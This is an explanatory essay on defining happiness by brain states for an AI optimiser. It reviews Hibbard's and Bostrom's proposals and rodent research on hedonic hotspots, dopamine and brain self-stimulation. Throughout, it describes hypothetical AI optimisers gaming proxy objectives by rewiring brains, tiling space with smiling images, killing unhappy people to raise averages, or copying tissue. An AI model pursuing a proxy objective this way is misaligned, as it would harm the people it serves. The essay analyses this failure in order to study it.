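# Brain-state definitions of happiness and how much of a person an optimiser must keep

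## What does it mean to define happiness by a brain state?

A brain-state definition of happiness identifies happiness with a physical process in the brain, such as a pattern of firing in certain cells or the release of certain chemicals in a certain place. The ambition behind it dates back at least to *Mathematical psychics* (1881), in which the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve between two times would be the amount of happiness in that period.

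AI researchers came to the idea with a different problem in mind. A machine built to maximise happiness needs a definition of happiness, and a definition that mentions only brains leaves it unclear what else the machine has reason to keep. It might need whole living people, or only the small amount of tissue that produces pleasure, or only a computer simulation of that tissue.

An optimiser, here, is a system that chooses the actions it expects to score highest on its objective, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible. A chess program is a weak optimiser with a narrow objective. The worry concerns very strong ones, which Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, call "machine superoptimizers". They prefer that word to "superintelligence" because people tend to associate intelligence with modesty and honesty, and neither follows from being good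 at reaching goals. A superoptimizer that makes paperclips need not be sentient, and its great skill at making them does not imply that it will one day judge that it has made enough.

### Why happiness needs a definition

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a function that takes any possible state of the world and returns a number proportional to the happiness in it. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it through other human concepts, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", only postpones the work, because those words need definitions too. The definitions have to end in things a program can use, which Bostrom takes to be mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

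A machine that pursues happiness needs a computable definition of it, but nobody has to write that definition. The machine might learn it from examples, as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. A trained classifier still outputs numbers, and its working definition of a cat is whatever makes those numbers high. A learned definition of happiness would also be computable, though possibly nobody could read it. Whether the definition is written or learned, it is a substitute for happiness, and the optimiser will pursue the substitute.

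### Faces, reports and brains

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal for teaching machines to recognise happiness. He wanted to give machines emotions rather than laws, because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine would look for loopholes. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it.

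Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised the proposal in *Magical Categories* and elsewhere. He asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would end up covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, since those might satisfy the learned recogniser and take few resources to make. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence would also be able to build good recognition of human expressions. That seems a reasonable answer to the microscopic pictures, but it doesn't address real human faces that smile for the wrong reason, so the plan could fail even if the recogniser worked perfectly. Hibbard (2015) later acknowledged this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, where he wrote that his earlier proposal might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness.

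Asking people how they feel, instead of watching their faces, is unreliable even when no machine is interfering with their answers. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish the pleasure or distress of a moment from a person's later rating of the whole episode, and describe experiments in which the two differ widely. In one, volunteers held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in for 90 seconds, with the same first minute followed by half a minute in which the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Of the 32 volunteers, 69 percent chose to repeat the longer trial. People remember such episodes by the worst moment and the end, and largely ignore how long they lasted. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute, at a milder level of discomfort, also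 improved patients' ratings of the procedure. A machine built to maximise retrospective ratings could therefore raise them by prolonging people's discomfort, as long as it ended gently.

Real-time reports avoid errors of memory, but a machine can still tamper with them. Hibbard considered a design in which the machine uses a detailed model of each person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. He saw that the machine could raise the ratings by changing the people being modelled. His remedy was to base the ratings on people as they are now, before the machine has changed them. This is sensible, but the machine then pursues what present people approve of, which is not quite the same as happiness.

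A brain state looks like a better definition of happiness than a smile or a rating. People can smile without feeling pleasure, and they can misreport their pleasure when they rate it, but the brain activity that produces pleasure is much harder to separate from it. Brain activity can also be described in physical units, the kind of term Bostrom's programmer was looking for. Kahneman and Riis (2005), writing about ordinary psychology in *Living, and thinking about it*, argued that a validated physiological measure could replace people's reports of momentary happiness. They thought the most promising candidate was the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. *The modern search for the Holy Grail* (2014), a review of the neuroscience of happiness, describes part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, as a sort of pleasure barometer,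 whose activity follows people's changing enjoyment as they eat chocolate until they have had enough.

Engineers have also begun to use brain signals to train machines. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using a person's brain signals as the feedback from which an artificial agent learns. The signals come from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) applies such signals to robots, so that a user can guide one without speaking or moving, and cites earlier work that used decoded "happy" and "sad" states as positive and negative reward. These signals reflect a person's response to what a machine is doing, which is much narrower than happiness in general, and the robots cannot perform surgery on the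 people who evaluate them.

Defining happiness by activity or chemistry in the brain, rather than by smiles, removes the gap between expression and feeling that made Hibbard's proposal fail. But it still leaves a superoptimizer free to produce that brain state by any means. Brain surgery, which is a way to cheat under an objective that counts smiles, becomes the most direct way to meet the objective.

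### The formula

A brain-state objective has the following general form:

maximise Σ h(state of i), summed over every system i in S, subject to total cost ≤ R

Each i is a system that might score, such as a person, a brain, a piece of tissue or a running program. The measure h turns the system's state into a number. S is the set of systems that count, and the membership condition is the part of the objective that determines S. R is the budget of matter, energy and computing power. Even a very powerful optimiser has finite resources within reach, so it does better with systems that score highly relative to the resources they use.

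Edgeworth considered much the same problem. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), a historical study, describes his task as maximising pleasure for a given set of sentient beings, and he modelled each individual as a mathematical function that reflected their capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth took the beings as given, but a strong optimiser can alter them, remove them or make new ones, so it can exploit any part of the formula that its designers leave open.

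Muehlhauser and Helm compare two ways of specifying pleasure, either of which could serve as the measure h. The first follows current neuroscience, in which a sensation becomes pleasant when small brain areas called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to it. A machine maximising this measure in humans would have reason to rework their brains. The second counts anything that functions as a reward signal, including a number inside a program. A machine maximising this measure could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at its maximum. The second measure also loosens the membership condition, since the thing with the reward signal no longer has to be human.

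Designers can also specify directly who counts. Hibbard proposes that they list the humans alive when the machine starts work, so that the machine gains nothing by creating new humans who are easier to please. The list goes out of date as people are born, so he suggests that existing members decide by consensus whom to add.

How a machine combines people's scores can determine who lives. Suppose three people score 2, 6 and 7, for a total of 15 and an average of 5. If the least happy person dies and is no longer counted, the total falls to 13 but the average rises to 6.5. A machine that maximised the average could therefore raise its result by killing her, as Hibbard warned in 2001. Maximising the total protects her only while her score stays above zero. Hibbard's later design restricts every score to the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0, so no death can raise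 the result through that person's own score. Adding a fourth system with a score of 4 to the original three lowers the average to 4.75 but raises the total to 19. An objective that uses the total, as the formula does, therefore rewards adding systems for as long as the membership condition admits them and the budget lasts.

Anyone who defines happiness by a brain state must also choose whether identical copies each count. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom argued that two brains in the same painful state contain twice the pain of one, because it is hard to believe that torturing somebody becomes less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. If the same holds for pleasure, an optimiser can increase total happiness by finding one good state and copying it.

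Scores also have to add up over time. Kahneman and colleagues gave three conditions that justify using Edgeworth's area under the curve, or something very like it. The conditions are that adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, that raising the pleasure of any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. These conditions hold exactly when the total is the sum over time of some non-decreasing function of momentary pleasure, so only the time spent at each level matters. A life that goes from misery to joy gets the same score as one that runs the other way, provided the momentary scores already include whatever people feel from memory and anticipation. Kahneman and colleagues did not think pleasure was all that mattered. They offered the theory only for cases where someone has already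 judged pleasure to be the relevant standard, whereas an optimiser with this objective applies that standard to everything.

### Marker objectives and experience objectives

Two programmers could both write "activity in hedonic hotspots" into an objective and mean different things. One wants the activity itself, so hers is a marker objective, which counts the physical pattern whether or not anything is felt. The other wants felt pleasure and treats the activity as evidence of it, so hers is an experience objective. The two objectives will mostly give the same results for ordinary living people, but different results for a slice of tissue in a dish or a program that reproduces the pattern.

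Under a marker objective, whether the tissue or software feels anything has no effect on what the optimiser does. It could be certain that the tissue feels nothing and still make more of it. Bostrom describes an AI that fills the universe with digital minds in euphoria and leaves out whatever is unnecessary "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition is a marker, the AI meets its objective even if those minds feel nothing.

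If the objective is experience, a system that feels nothing scores zero, however good its pattern looks. The optimiser would have to act on its best estimate of whether a system feels anything, and this could lead it to favour simulations over people even if the simulations probably feel nothing. Suppose it gave a simulation only a 5 percent chance of feeling anything, but a simulation that did feel would yield a hundred times as much pleasure as a living person from the same resources. The simulation's expected yield would then be five times the person's.

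It is also unclear how to specify an experience objective. As Hibbard points out, an AI has no direct access to the world, so its objective has to refer to its own model of the world, and errors in the model become errors in the objective. His example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry its hair with it. Programmers have no agreed test for feeling that they could apply to such a model. A programmer who fixes a physical criterion in advance has written a marker objective with a more complicated marker. To keep an experience objective, she would have to leave the criterion open so that the machine could revise it as evidence came in.

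### Pleasure, mood and satisfaction with life

The word "happiness" covers several things, and anyone writing a brain-state objective has to choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes three main accounts of happiness as a state of mind. Hedonists identify it with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Emotional state theorists identify it with a person's overall emotional condition, including moods and parts of emotions that she may not be aware of. Life satisfaction theorists identify it with a favourable attitude towards one's life.

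A person can have one of these without the others. Someone in deep distress might keep so busy that most of her hours are pleasant and she cries only in the odd quiet moment, and a hedonist might have to call her happy. An artist might suffer a great deal yet wholeheartedly affirm his life. Governments mostly ask about satisfaction. The OECD (2025) reports in its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being that by 2023 close to 90 percent of its member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

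A brain-state objective usually defines happiness as momentary pleasure. The brain measures proposed for happiness mostly track how a person feels right now, and the formula can only add up momentary scores. Judging one's life as a whole takes memory, values and some idea of what a life is, and nobody has a simple physical measure of that judgement. Enjoying a taste seems to require much less, and neuroscientists have made real progress in finding where in the brain that pleasure arises.

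## Which brain processes produce pleasure, and which produce only wanting?

Most of the evidence about what causes pleasure in the brain comes from rats tasting sugar. A rat can't rate its own pleasure, so for decades researchers concluded that a rat enjoyed a food if it pressed a lever to get it or chose it over something else. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) objected that this method assumes animals want rewards exactly as much as they like them. Wanting is the motivational pull that makes an animal seek out a reward, and liking is the pleasure reaction once the reward arrives. The two usually occur together, but a programmer choosing the measure h in a brain-state objective needs to know whether one can occur without the other, because an optimiser that maximised wanting by mistake could fill the world with craving instead of pleasure.

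### Measuring liking in a rat

A test of liking must not require effort from the animal. The standard one, the taste reactivity test, began with newborn babies, who on the day they are born relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, trace the method to Steiner's descriptions of infants in the early 1970s, which Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted for rats.

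An experimenter first operates on the rat to fit a thin tube that runs from the top of its head into its mouth. Once the rat has recovered, the experimenter puts it in a chamber with a transparent floor and pumps a millilitre of sugar solution through the tube over one minute. The rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything. A camera films its face in a mirror under the floor, and an observer scores the film in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame.

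Observers count rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and paw licking as signs of liking. They count gapes, head shakes, face washing, forelimb flailing and rubbing the chin on the floor as signs of disgust. If the rat only moves its mouth or lets the liquid drip out, they score the reaction as neutral. Some of these actions come in long bouts, so observers count them in blocks of time. Rhythmic tongue protrusions score one point for every two seconds and paw licking one point for every five, which stops the most common actions from dominating the total.

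These movements can change even when the taste stays the same, which suggests they aren't simple reflexes to sweetness and bitterness. Rats normally gape at a strong salt solution, but they react to it with liking when they are short of salt. They also gape at sugar after an experimenter has paired it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A recollection in *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes rats that avoided sugar equally whether it had come before nausea or before an electric shock to the feet. Only the rats that had been sick showed disgust at it. So the reactions seem to depend specifically on how pleasant or unpleasant the animal finds the taste, rather than on whether it is willing to consume it.

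The test is limited because the brainstem can produce all the basic movements by itself. Rats still make them after researchers have cut the brainstem off from the forebrain. Castro and colleagues explain that these rats can no longer adjust their reactions when they are hungry or have learned that a taste makes them ill. A single lick of the lips is therefore weak evidence of forebrain activity, and a change in the reactions after learning is much better evidence.

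### Taking dopamine away

Roy Wise and colleagues proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of rewards and that blocking it removes that pleasure. Wise later withdrew this claim, known as the anhedonia hypothesis, but by then it had become popular wisdom. Dopamine had been the obvious candidate for the brain's pleasure chemical because food, sex and addictive drugs all activate dopamine systems, and animals work less for rewards after receiving drugs that block dopamine.

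Berridge and Robinson tested the hypothesis by destroying dopamine neurons in rats. They injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a poison that kills these neurons, at a point where the fibres to the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens, both deep in the forebrain, run close together. Ten control rats received an injection without the poison. Rats with this kind of damage will starve to death next to food, so the experimenters fed them by stomach tube. They wanted to know whether liking survives when wanting has gone, so they analysed only the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the 17 days after surgery. These rats had lost on average 90 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 percent in the accumbens.

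Sugar produced as many liking reactions in these rats as in the controls, and a stronger solution produced more than a weaker one. Bitter quinine still produced disgust. The eight rats that had lost more than 98 percent of their neostriatal dopamine showed, if anything, more liking than the controls, with an average of 5.9 reactions against 3.3.

The brainstem can produce the movements on its own, so the poison might have disconnected the face from the forebrain and left only a reflex. To check this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the rats a new sweet solution followed by lithium chloride, three times. The rats switched from liking to disgust, as the controls did. Rats without a connected forebrain can't make this switch. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased liking in the damaged rats, as it does in normal rats.

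The study's weakness is that only three rats had lost more than 99 percent of their dopamine in both areas. One of the three made as many liking reactions after the nausea training as before it, although its disgust reactions rose. An earlier experiment, *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), had also found normal liking, but the average dopamine loss was only 85 percent and it took no measurements in the accumbens. A defender of the old view could still say that a trace of dopamine is enough for pleasure.

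Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that mice that cannot make dopamine still preferred sugar to water. They counted licks at a spout, so the result concerns intake rather than facial reactions, but it shows that an animal without dopamine can tell a good taste from a dull one and act on the difference. Studies of drugs that block dopamine receptors support the same conclusion. Parker and colleagues had reported that one of these drugs, pimozide, gradually reduced liking when the taste lasted several minutes, but according to Berridge and Robinson, the disagreeing researchers later re-examined the effect together and failed to reproduce it.

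### Adding more of it

Extra dopamine can make mice want sugar more without making them like it more, which is evidence that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards* (Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues, 2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves them only 10 percent of the normal dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons. These mice have 70 percent more dopamine in those gaps than ordinary mice. They ate and drank more, and in a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, needed fewer trials to learn the task, paused less often and were harder to distract. But they showed no more liking than ordinary mice when the sugar touched their tongues.

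*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that in the part of the accumbens where opioid drugs increase liking, dopamine stimulation increases wanting to eat as effectively as the opioids do but leaves liking unchanged. Together with the experiments that removed dopamine, this makes a strong case, at least for tastes in rodents, that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards but doesn't make them pleasant.

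### Hotspots and coldspots

Morphine and related opioid drugs increase liking in rats, so researchers asked where in the brain these drugs act. Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, mapped the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, a strip of tissue of nearly three cubic millimetres. They fitted 44 rats with injection tubes that ended at points about a third of a millimetre apart and together covered the whole medial shell. They injected DAMGO, a drug that activates the mu-opioid receptor, into each site. To measure how far each injection reached, they stained the tissue around the injection in other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, and found the strongest effect within about 0.2 millimetres.

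The drug increased liking for sugar at only one site, a hedonic hotspot of about one cubic millimetre towards the top and front of the shell. Both doses more than doubled liking there, and the higher dose tripled it. In the same rats, the drug increased eating at nearly every site in the medial shell, except for a thin strip at the very front. In a coldspot about a millimetre behind the hotspot, it reduced liking for sugar but more than quadrupled the amount of food the rats ate.

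Opioids therefore produce pleasure only when they act in the right place. In most of the accumbens they seem to drive wanting, as dopamine does. In *Dopamine or opioid stimulation of nucleus accumbens similarly amplify cue-triggered ‘wanting’*, Peciña and Berridge (2013) found that either kind of stimulation, anywhere in the medial shell or the neighbouring core, made rats pursue a reward more strongly in response to a signal they had learned to associate with it.

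Researchers have since mapped hotspots in several other areas. The table combines accounts from Berridge and Kringelbach, Castro and colleagues, and Murata and Berridge's *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026). Orexin is a chemical messenger involved in hunger and arousal, anandamide is a cannabis-like substance that the brain makes, and muscimol is a drug that quiets neurons.

| Area of the rat brain | Where the hotspot lies | What increases liking there | Where the coldspot lies |
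|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, medial shell | Upper front, about 1 mm³ | Mu, delta and kappa opioids, anandamide, orexin, muscimol | Rear |
| Ventral pallidum | Rear half, about 0.8 mm³ | Mu opioids, orexin | Front half |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Front, near the midline | Opioids, orexin | Rear, towards the side |
| Insula | Far rear | Opioids, orexin | Front |
| Brainstem, near the parabrachial nucleus | Not mapped in detail | Benzodiazepines such as diazepam | None reported |
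| Olfactory tubercle | Front, near the midline | Mu opioids, orexin, muscimol | Front, towards the side |

The hotspots depend on one another to some extent. Stimulating the hotspot in either the accumbens or the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output, also activates the other. Blocking opioid signals in either one stops opioid stimulation of the other from increasing liking. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) reports a similar dependence between chemicals. Anandamide in the accumbens hotspot increased liking, but not when it was injected with the opioid blocker naloxone. Naloxone alone didn't change liking, so this hotspot can intensify a pleasure that doesn't otherwise depend on the hotspot. The ventral pallidum hotspot is the exception, since damage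 to it turns liking for sugar into disgust.

More firing in a hotspot often doesn't produce more pleasure. Muscimol, for example, increases liking in the accumbens by inhibiting neurons. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) recorded from one of the two main types of output neuron in the same shell in mice. In the front part, the activity of these neurons dropped while the mice drank condensed milk. When the researchers used light to make the neurons there fire, the mice drank less and avoided the chamber where the stimulation happened. Stimulation at the rear had no significant effect on drinking, though 7 of the 11 mice in that group drank less, so the difference may be one of degree. This is useful evidence from an independent laboratory, but the study measured licks and consumption, so it can't show directly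 what happened to liking.

The direction is reversed in the ventral pallidum. Berridge and Kringelbach describe early results suggesting that exciting neurons in its hotspot with light can double liking reactions. If an objective rewarded "activity in hedonic hotspots" without specifying which neurons should fire and which should fall silent, an optimiser might drive some cells in the wrong direction.

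### The olfactory tubercle

The newest entry in the table is the olfactory tubercle, which lies at the base of the forebrain, next to the accumbens, and receives signals about smell. The experiment behind this entry shows clearly what a hotspot does. Murata and Berridge fitted 13 rats with tubes to the inner front part of the tubercle and another 13 with tubes to the outer front part, though one tube in the second group missed its target. Each rat received DAMGO, orexin, muscimol and a drug-free injection on different days. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, the experimenters ran a 1 percent sugar solution into the rat's mouth, weak enough to leave room for liking to rise.

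In the inner part, liking rose to 173 percent of the drug-free level with DAMGO, 183 percent with orexin and 198 percent with muscimol. The rats occasionally showed disgust at the weak sugar. DAMGO cut these reactions to 36 percent of the drug-free level, and orexin cut them to 49 percent. Murata and Berridge tested only one dose of each drug, so nobody knows how much further liking could rise.

In the outer part, DAMGO reduced liking to 61 percent of the drug-free level, and the other two drugs had no significant effect. This coldspot is less certain than the hotspot because the overall test for differences between treatments was not significant (p = 0.21), and the finding rests on a follow-up comparison between DAMGO and the drug-free injection. But the two parts of the tubercle differed very clearly in their response to DAMGO. Murata and Berridge write in their abstract that DAMGO in the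 outer part increased disgust, but their results show no significant change.

They then used Fos staining in 12 more rats to see what else became active after DAMGO reached the new hotspot. Fos rose by 212 percent in the ventral pallidum hotspot and by 175 percent in the orbitofrontal one, which fits the idea that hotspots work as a network. But neither increase was statistically significant after correction for comparing 22 regions (q = 0.16 and 0.198, threshold 0.05), and the accumbens hotspot showed no significant rise even before correction. Only the increase in the ventral tegmental area, the source of much of the forebrain's dopamine, remained significant. So the best-supported distant effect of stimulating this liking hotspot was in a system that drives wanting. The evidence for a network of hotspots still comes mainly from the earlier blocking experiments in the accumbens and pallidum.

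The most important result for a brain-state objective is that the hotspot amplified liking reactions to sugar, but the drugs produced none before the sugar arrived. Murata and Berridge conclude that the extra liking requires both the drug and the taste, and they define enhancement as a stronger response to sugar, not as a response that appears without it.

Some evidence suggests that a rat that isn't licking its lips might still be enjoying something other than a taste. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats come to prefer a place where they have received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, but not a place where they have received them elsewhere in the medial shell. The hotspot injections evidently had some value to the rats even without sugar. They may have amplified whatever mild pleasures the place already offered, or produced a good feeling of their own that a test based on taste can't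 detect.

The new hotspot also shows that the map is incomplete. In 2005, Peciña and Berridge had injected DAMGO into the medial olfactory tubercle as a control site and found no effect on liking, but they had only six control rats, divided between the tubercle and another area. Researchers may have missed other hotspots for the same reason.

### Do the findings apply to people?

The evidence so far concerns liking as a facial reaction, which is not a report of feeling. Berridge and Kringelbach accept this and write "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction, with or without conscious pleasure. Others doubt that animal experiments can reveal anything about feeling, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes the views of two prominent critics. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that people's own reports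 are the only reliable evidence of it, and that science cannot settle whether animals feel anything when they react. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions need concepts that only humans have, so a growling dog is almost certainly not angry.

Berridge answers that the demand for certainty is a double standard, since nobody is certain of what another adult feels either. He also argues that people can have emotional reactions without feeling them. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, but their reported mood did not change. Angry faces had the opposite effect. In another experiment, cocaine users chose a drug infusion over salt water even though the dose was too low for them to feel. But pouring, paying and choosing are closer to wanting than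 to liking, so these results are better evidence for unfelt motivation than for unfelt pleasure.

An objective that counts liking reactions, or the brain activity behind them, is a marker objective whether LeDoux or Berridge is right, so their dispute matters less to a programmer than it might seem.

Activity in a hotspot can mislead even as a marker of pleasure. In *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, Tanaka and Tanabe (2026) studied the rear of the ventral pallidum, the hotspot whose loss reduces liking most. They counted recently active neurons there in 21 mice that had tasted water, sweet saccharin or bitter quinine. About 0.3 percent of cells were active after water and about 1.2 percent after quinine, while saccharin produced no significant increase over water. Earlier recordings had found the opposite, with neurons there firing faster for sugar. Tanaka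 and Tanabe suggest that timing explains the difference. The earlier recordings covered one second after the taste arrived, whereas the new counts reflect the whole test, including two minutes of tasting. Neurons might respond to sweetness with a short, intense burst and to bitterness with weaker, longer firing.

If they are right, an objective that summed activity in this hotspot over several minutes, as the formula for total happiness sums momentary scores, could rate a bitter taste above a sweet one. The ventral pallidum might still be essential to pleasure, but a useful measure would have to distinguish between its cells, or between patterns of firing over time.

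The findings are less certain for people than for rats, because the injection experiments needed to locate hotspots in healthy human brains would be unethical. The human maps are therefore extrapolations. Berridge and Kringelbach estimate that a hotspot of one cubic millimetre in a rat would correspond to about one cubic centimetre in a person, if it scales with the size of the brain. The experiments also deal almost entirely with taste. Brain scans suggest that food, sex, music and company activate overlapping areas in people, which is some reason to think the findings apply to other pleasures, but scans can't show that those areas cause the pleasure. Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan also produced most of the experiments on liking, so the maps would be more reliable if other groups repeated the experiments with the same facial measure.

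Drugs offer the most direct test in people, and the results are mixed. Opioid blockers have had inconsistent effects on the pleasure that people report. This is less surprising if opioids in the hotspots mostly intensify pleasure than if they produce it. In rats, the opioid blocker naloxone did not change ordinary liking when it was put into the accumbens hotspot. Berridge and Robinson argue that people still report pleasure from drugs when their dopamine is blocked, but they also list the euphoria that some dopamine-raising drugs cause as a possible problem for their theory. The separation of liking from wanting is therefore well supported in rodents and plausible in people, but the exact location of human hotspots is little more than an informed guess.

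### What the optimiser would get for its effort

Suppose a programmer who wants to maximise pleasure sets h to the amount of dopamine in the accumbens. The optimiser could then raise h by producing creatures like the mutant mice, which ran harder for sugar but didn't like it any more. A stronger optimiser would push dopamine far beyond the levels in these experiments, which give no evidence that pleasure would appear at some higher level. The optimiser could therefore work perfectly and still fail to increase pleasure.

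Opioid activity in the hotspots is a better target, but it has a peculiarity that matters a great deal to an optimiser looking for savings. As a crude model,

liking = g × s

where s is the reaction that a taste would produce without the drug, and g is the amplification. In the inner olfactory tubercle, DAMGO gave a g of about 1.73. If s is zero, liking is zero however large g becomes. An optimiser that had to produce liking would therefore need to keep some source of s. In the experiments the source was sugar on a rat's tongue, though nothing in them rules out an artificial signal sent along the same nerves.

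An objective that counts the opioid activity itself doesn't include s. The optimiser could keep the hotspot, flood it with the right chemical and remove everything that had supplied something to enjoy. It would get the highest possible score even though, if the crude model is right, there would be no liking.

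## What did electrical stimulation of the brain do to animals and people?

In the early 1950s, researchers began putting electrodes into the brains of rats and psychiatric patients. Both pressed levers or buttons hundreds or thousands of times to switch the current on. These experiments are the origin of wireheading, the direct stimulation of the reward system in place of the things that normally activate it. Most of the evidence that wireheads feel the bliss people usually imagine is this pressing, but an animal would also press if it wanted the current without enjoying it.

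### The misplaced electrode

James Olds came to McGill University in the autumn of 1953, interested in theories of motivation but with no experience of working with animals or brains. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him to operate on rats. In *Peter M. Milner*, a memoir for the Society for Neuroscience, Milner recalls that he had already tried stimulating the reticular activating system, a part of the brainstem that controls arousal, while rats ran a maze. Almost all the rats behaved as if the current were a punishment and avoided the places where they had received it.

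Olds aimed his first solo electrode at the same system. He let the rat wander on a bench top and stimulated it with a hand-held switch. It sniffed around the place where the current had come on, and went back there if he moved it away. Milner was sceptical and said he would believe it if the rat would work for the current in a Skinner box, a small cage with a lever that delivers a reward. McGill's psychology department didn't own one, so he built one, and the rat passed the test easily.

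Milner then put an electrode at the same coordinates in another rat, and nothing happened. An X-ray of the first rat's head showed that its electrode had ended up far from its target, near the septal area at the front of the brain. Olds had probably bent the wire before the dental cement set. They never confirmed the exact position, because by the time they killed the rat its brain was too infected to examine.

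Olds gave differing accounts of the discovery. Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints his 1956 account, in which the rat received a mild shock whenever it entered corner A of a large box. It returned several times on the first day, then went elsewhere and fell asleep. The experimenters thought it had returned out of curiosity. They began to think of the current as a reward only on the second day, when they found that they could steer the rat almost anywhere by stimulating it for each step in the right direction. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1970) wrote that the rat stayed in the corner after the third stimulation with "an excited and happy look", and that he was already convinced it had come back for more. The 1956 account, which doesn't mention a happy look, is probably closer to what happened.

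One of the first experiments tested the current against food. The experimenters starved the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. They stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without reaching the food.

### Pressing rates and the name "pleasure centre"

For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner needed a measure that they could apply to many rats with electrodes in different places. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, each press of a large lever sent a brief current into the rat's brain. For another half hour, the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second periods and calculated the share of periods in which the rat pressed at least once. A site was rewarding if the rat pressed more when the lever worked,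 punishing if it pressed less, and neutral if the current made no difference.

The rates in later experiments were remarkable. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how they varied with the position of the electrode:

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
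| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| No current | About 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |

One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the forebrain, which pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Olds took this as a sign that animals could have enough of the current at forebrain sites but stopped only from exhaustion at hypothalamic sites.

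Rewarding sites were also common. In an early survey of 76 electrodes spread through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced repeated pressing, 11 produced avoidance and the rest had no effect on motivation.

The word "pleasure" became attached to these sites before the scientific paper appeared. In March 1954, the Montreal Star announced a brain "Pleasure Area" across its front page. Milner recalls that he and Olds thought some of the report was exaggerated, and wrote to the newspaper to complain that it had appeared before any scientific review. Their paper, published that December, had "positive reinforcement" in its title and called stimulation rewarding in the sense that an animal would give it to itself frequently and for long periods, which is a definition based only on behaviour. But Olds titled his 1956 Scientific American article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, and the term remained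 in use.

### What were the rats working for?

Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was a reward. Some suggested that it merely agitated the rat, which then kept hitting a large lever in a small box. Others thought that each press left an unpleasant after-effect that the next one relieved, like scratching a mosquito bite.

Olds answered both objections with a maze experiment. Hungry rats ran through the maze for brain stimulation about as fast as other rats ran for food, and they made fewer mistakes with practice, which agitation alone wouldn't explain. They also ran well on the first trial of the day, long after any itch from the previous day's current should have faded. Their average time on that trial fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 12 on the fourth.

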